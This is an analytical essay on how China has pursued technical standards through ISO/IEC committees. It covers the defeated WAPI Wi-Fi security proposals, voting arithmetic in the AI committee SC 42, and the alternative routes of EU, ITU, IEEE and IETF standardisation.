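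After China's second proposal passed its ballot in 2010, the IEEE paid more attention to who sat in the national delegations. *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in Dallas in Nov 2010* (Myles, 2010) noted that many 802.11 participants would probably attend the next SC 6 meeting, some with the IEEE and others with their national bodies. The following April, *ISO & 802 Security* (Kraemer, 2011) set out plans to recruit delegates who could defend the IEEE's security standards in person. Kraemer wanted the engineers to keep to technical arguments and leave the political and legal ones to others. *JTC1 Standing Committee Meeting Minutes for September 2011 Interim Meeting* (McCann, 2011) records that by September the group was encouraging its members to join their national bodies.

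All of this was ordinary lobbying, and Chinese companies can do the same. Lobbying works best for an organisation that already has members in many countries. The IEEE said it had experts from more than 30 countries, while a Chinese working group drafting a national standard may have none outside China.

A new project also needs at least five countries to provide experts to draft the standard. Voting yes requires little of a national body, but each expert needs time and a travel budget for several years.

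### WAPI's opponents and supporters

The coalition against WAPI formed before ISO and IEC received the proposal. According to Gao, the first public criticism came from the US Information Technology Office, a Beijing trade group representing American technology companies. The IEEE, Intel and the US government soon joined. They were opposing China's mandate at that point, but many of the same companies and engineers were still involved when WAPI came to a vote.

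#### The 2006 ballot

IT World Canada reported the number of votes against each proposal, citing a statement by ISO. If Gao's totals of 30 and 31 countries include abstentions, the full result was:

| | WAPI | 802.11i |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 8 | 24 |
| Against | 17 | 3 |
| Abstentions (from Gao's totals) | 5 | 4 |

On these figures, 11 of WAPI's opponents would have had to switch sides for it to pass. This was a heavy defeat, though WAPI would have needed 15 to switch if every country outside its camp had voted no.

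Only three countries voted against the IEEE's 802.11i, so at least five of the eight that supported WAPI did not oppose its rival. Some probably voted for both. New Zealand's national body approved 802.11i but did not regard it as "the final step in the journey", and saw useful elements in WAPI, according to InformationWeek.

An unnamed official at SAC said that other countries' diplomatic relations with the United States had influenced their votes on WAPI, according to NBC News' *Chinese wireless encryption system rejected*. That may be true of some countries, which had no reason to admit it on a comment form. But WAPI's secret cipher and incompatibility with Wi-Fi gave countries enough reason to vote no even without diplomatic pressure.

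Countries also changed allies from one issue to the next. At a later SC 6 meeting, China and France complained that the name and content of a project on cooperation with the IEEE had been changed without approval. But France joined the United States and the United Kingdom in stopping China from reopening the WAPI project.

#### The 2010 project

The second attempt began with more goodwill. In 2009 the committee passed a resolution welcoming a new application for WAPI as an alternative method, ARN reported. The Linux kernel's *WAPI Overview*, a guide for programmers, reports that a majority voted in favour, with the United States and the United Kingdom as the main opponents. Both worried that a separate Chinese document would not keep up with the IEEE's frequent updates. Myles (2010), in *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in Orlando in March 2010*, confirms that the project passed.

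None of these sources gives the votes country by country. According to later accounts, South Korea and Switzerland took part in the comment talks, but China's other two reported partners, the Czech Republic and Kenya, did not. The IEEE's records mention a Swiss compromise document and no Czech or Kenyan contribution, which fits these accounts but does not prove them.

If the accounts are right, China had only two active partners on a project that had needed five countries to start. Two large national bodies and the IEEE's specialists opposed it. The project had not advanced between its approval and September 2010, according to *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in Hawaii in Sept 2010* (Myles, 2010). A shortage of drafters cannot fully explain the lack of progress, because the project never reached drafting. But more active partners could have pressed for an end to the comment talks or offered compromises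 earlier.

In July 2011 the IEEE's group also discussed a more permanent solution, a rule that SC 6 should not add functions to IEEE 802 standards without the IEEE's agreement. The rule would have covered WAPI. But the IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2011) acknowledged that national bodies "always have the right to make standards". A company or association can persuade countries but cannot veto their decisions.

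China could also turn to SC 27, the security subcommittee. The Hawaii minutes mention progress there on TePA, WAPI's authentication method, which supports Chinese accounts that TePA entered an International Standard around that time. SC 27 had different experts from SC 6, and its members did not have to decide whether Wi-Fi needed a second security system.

The argument with the IEEE continued after WAPI's withdrawal. More than ten years later, Stanley (2022), who chaired the IEEE's Wi-Fi working group, was still answering Chinese objections to the final draft of a newer edition of the wireless standard.

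### Votes in SC 42

SC 42 is a much larger committee than SC 6, and it has grown quickly:

| Committee | Date | P-members | O-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | December 2020 | 31 | 16 |
| SC 42 | September 2025 | 49 | 26 |
| SC 6 | 2021 | 19 | 34 |

The 2020 figures come from an archived ISO page, and the SC 6 figures come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 6's *SC 6 Business Plan 2021* (2021).

SC 42's larger membership makes it easier for China to find partners for a new project but harder to win the vote. Both committees require at least five participating countries, so China needs four partners, which it can seek among 48 other members in SC 42 but only 18 in SC 6. If every P-member voted for or against, seven countries could block a new project in SC 6, while blocking one in SC 42 would take 17. To win in SC 42, China would need 33 votes, including its own.

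Many of those votes would come from countries that take little part in the work. More than 35 countries and 250 experts took part in SC 42's plenary in Singapore in April 2026, according to InDiplomacy (2026). SC 42 had 49 P-members the previous September, so some probably sent nobody.

#### Singapore's testing proposal

Singapore used the plenary to promote its own proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would cover benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. The proposal builds on AI Verify, a set of testing tools from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Side events included a training workshop with ANSI, the American national body, and an event for companies that test AI systems.

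Like the Chinese projects in SC 42, Singapore's proposal started from national work and went to an international committee for drafting. But Singapore has no domestic rival to Nvidia or OpenAI to protect, which may make its motives easier to trust. Its proposal also competes with China's standard for testing large models. If SC 42 publishes a general method for testing generative AI first, China will have to explain what its own method adds.

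#### Opposition to Chinese projects

SC 42 keeps its ballots in members-only files, so there is no public record of how each country voted on the Chinese-led drafts. The best public evidence is still the 2024 meeting in Versailles, where the United States and the United Kingdom objected to a Chinese proposal and seven countries abstained, but the project went ahead. The same two countries had opposed WAPI in 2010 and also failed to stop it at the ballot.

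European countries have more votes between them. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists delegations from 25 P-members at its São Paulo plenary in May, ten of them from the EU. If SC 42 has a similar mix, its EU members could stop a new Chinese project without American help. But they would have to vote together, and none of them objected to the Chinese proposal at Versailles.

Governments that are uneasy about China but have no technical objection may abstain instead of voting no. Their abstentions would help a modest Chinese proposal, but they would have a reason to vote no if a proposal threatened products already on the market.

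### Studies of Chinese influence

Researchers disagree about how much influence China has in standards bodies, partly because they measure different things. Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022) examines China's membership, leadership, contributions and new projects in ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, and its leadership in ISO. It describes China's gains in ISO as "small but growing". *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) combines participation figures for ISO, IEC and ITU with case studies, including ones on facial recognition, 5G and self-driving vehicles.

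The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) found that the Chinese government wanted more influence in standards organisations. The report saw "no cause for concern" at the time that China might gain unfair influence, because the organisations' rules and procedures seemed strong enough to prevent it. It drew on interviews with specialists in standards, technology policy and US-China relations, and on data about the organisations' membership.

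Officials in Washington feared that Chinese participants were subverting the rules of international standards organisations, and Congress asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, to study the problem. Carnegie Endowment (2021) looked at what American businesses had told NIST and described the extent of such manipulation as "largely unknown". The businesses' comments are useful evidence of what participants have noticed, but they cannot show how often manipulation happens, since companies with a complaint may be more likely to write in.

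Other researchers are more concerned. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* treats both states' attempts to influence ISO and IEC and the organisations' own structural weaknesses as threats to the system. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation based on a new database of ISO's work, finds that political, economic and strategic factors all drive standardisation there. This applies to every country, so evidence of political motives does not by itself show Chinese control.

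Voo and Creemers (2021), in *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies*, warn that judging China's actual influence takes detailed work, because so many organisations, companies and governments are involved. In SC 42, for example, China's influence looks much greater when measured by its share of experts than by its share of votes. China had about 13% of the experts in 2025, 8% of the projects in progress and 2% of the P-members' votes.

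None of these figures measures bloc voting. A good test would compare how the same countries voted on Chinese proposals and on similar proposals from elsewhere, over many ballots. It would also have to account for the quality of the drafts, since countries might support a Chinese draft because it was good. Outsiders cannot run this test for SC 42 without public ballot records.

The older studies are also out of date for AI. Most appeared in 2021 or 2022, when SC 42 had published few documents and China had led only a handful of them. The Atlantic Council said explicitly that its finding described the situation at the time. But later events do not contradict it, because the Chinese-led documents went through ordinary committee work and other countries could change them.

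### Chinese, American and European policy

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, calls for faster work on technical standards through ISO, IEC and ITU. It gives Chinese experts political backing for their work in SC 42, although it does not favour SC 42 over ITU. According to SESEC, at the symposium CESI held in April 2026, Huawei reported on SC 42, a state research academy on ITU, and Alibaba on work at the IETF, the internet standards body. Officials from three government departments, including the Ministry of Commerce, attended.

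The White House published America's AI Action Plan three days before China published its own. The American plan states that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it calls for American officials to counter authoritarian influence in standards bodies. In June 2025, the Commerce Department also turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, partly to help ensure American "dominance of international AI standards".

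This policy makes SC 42 more important to Washington and probably increases opposition to Chinese proposals there. But the United States still has only one vote, so American officials would have to persuade other countries, and talk of dominance may not help them with countries that do not want either power to control AI standards.

American policy also supports alternatives to SC 42. In February 2026 the center began an initiative on standards for AI agents that encourages open-source protocols and industry-led work. If agents everywhere adopted such protocols, ISO/IEC status would help a Chinese competitor less, because developers would already have a common technology.

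#### The EU's own committee

The EU has its own route for standards that support its AI Act. The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee JTC 21 does the work. Once the Commission has cited one of these "harmonised" standards in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk AI system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An International Standard does not create this presumption by itself.

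China has no vote in JTC 21, and SAC cannot propose a standard there as it can in SC 42. Chinese companies can try to take part through European subsidiaries and national committees.

SC 42's work can still reach Europe, because JTC 21 may adopt international texts. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, became a European standard in 2024, and SESEC calls it a foundation for JTC 21's own work. When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, their members must make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. A Chinese-led document that took this path would therefore be adopted far more widely than through ISO and IEC alone.

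This is a remote prospect for most Chinese standards. The AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas many SC 42 documents help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives. JTC 21 has to fill that gap with European texts. The EU's policy therefore makes SC 42 status less valuable to companies that mainly want to comply with the AI Act, but it raises the value of the few documents JTC 21 can use, such as those on terminology and risk management.

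### ITU, IEEE and IETF

Chinese companies also work on AI standards in three organisations that decide differently from ISO and IEC:

| Organisation | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies, with experts who draft | One vote per country |
| ITU | Governments, plus companies that pay to join | Mostly by consensus; only governments can vote |
| IEEE | Individuals or companies, depending on the project | By vote, usually with 75% needed |
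| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | By "rough consensus", without formal votes |

#### Governments in ITU

ITU is the closest substitute for ISO and IEC. Nearly every national government belongs to it, so its standards probably count as international under the TBT Agreement. The telecommunications annex to the WTO's services agreement also names ITU and ISO as relevant standards bodies, which could help China defend a rule on network services.

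SAC represents China in ISO and IEC, while MIIT, the industry ministry, represents it in ITU, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. Other countries often divide the work in a similar way, so a telecommunications ministry that supports a Chinese proposal in ITU may have no say over its national body's vote in SC 42.

Some proposals from Chinese companies have failed at the ITU too. Huawei and its partners proposed a new internet architecture there, known as New IP, but it did not win approval. Western governments and internet engineers objected that it duplicated the IETF's work and could give states more control over networks. The IEEE had made a similar objection about duplication against WAPI, so moving a proposal to a forum of governments does not remove the problem of an established competitor.

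#### Companies and engineers in the IEEE and IETF

The IEEE is more open to Chinese companies than its role in the WAPI dispute might suggest. In some projects each company has one vote, so its engineers don't have to attend meetings for years to earn individual voting rights, as they did in the Wi-Fi group. WeBank, a Chinese online bank, led work on the IEEE's 2021 guide to federated learning, a way to train one model on data that stays with several owners.

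Some countries may not treat an IEEE standard as international, but it can later enter ISO and IEC under a cooperation agreement between the IEEE and ISO. A standard that a Chinese company got through the IEEE could therefore reach ISO and IEC after foreign engineers had already reviewed it.

Countries do not vote in the IETF. Participants speak for themselves, and the chairs of each working group judge whether it has reached rough consensus. Chinese researchers have already proposed agent protocols there. Support from the Chinese government would not be enough to get one accepted, but a protocol that engineers from several countries had tested would have a reasonable chance.

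A Chinese company that wanted foreign developers to use its agent protocol would benefit more from an IETF standard than an ISO/IEC one, because those developers already rely on IETF standards for the web and email. But an IETF standard would be less useful to a government defending a compulsory rule in the WTO, where the IETF's status is less certain than ISO's.

After the ITU or IEEE publishes a standard, SAC could still propose it to SC 42 under the adoption process if the publisher agreed. Other countries would then be voting on a document that, unlike WAPI, people from outside China had helped to write.
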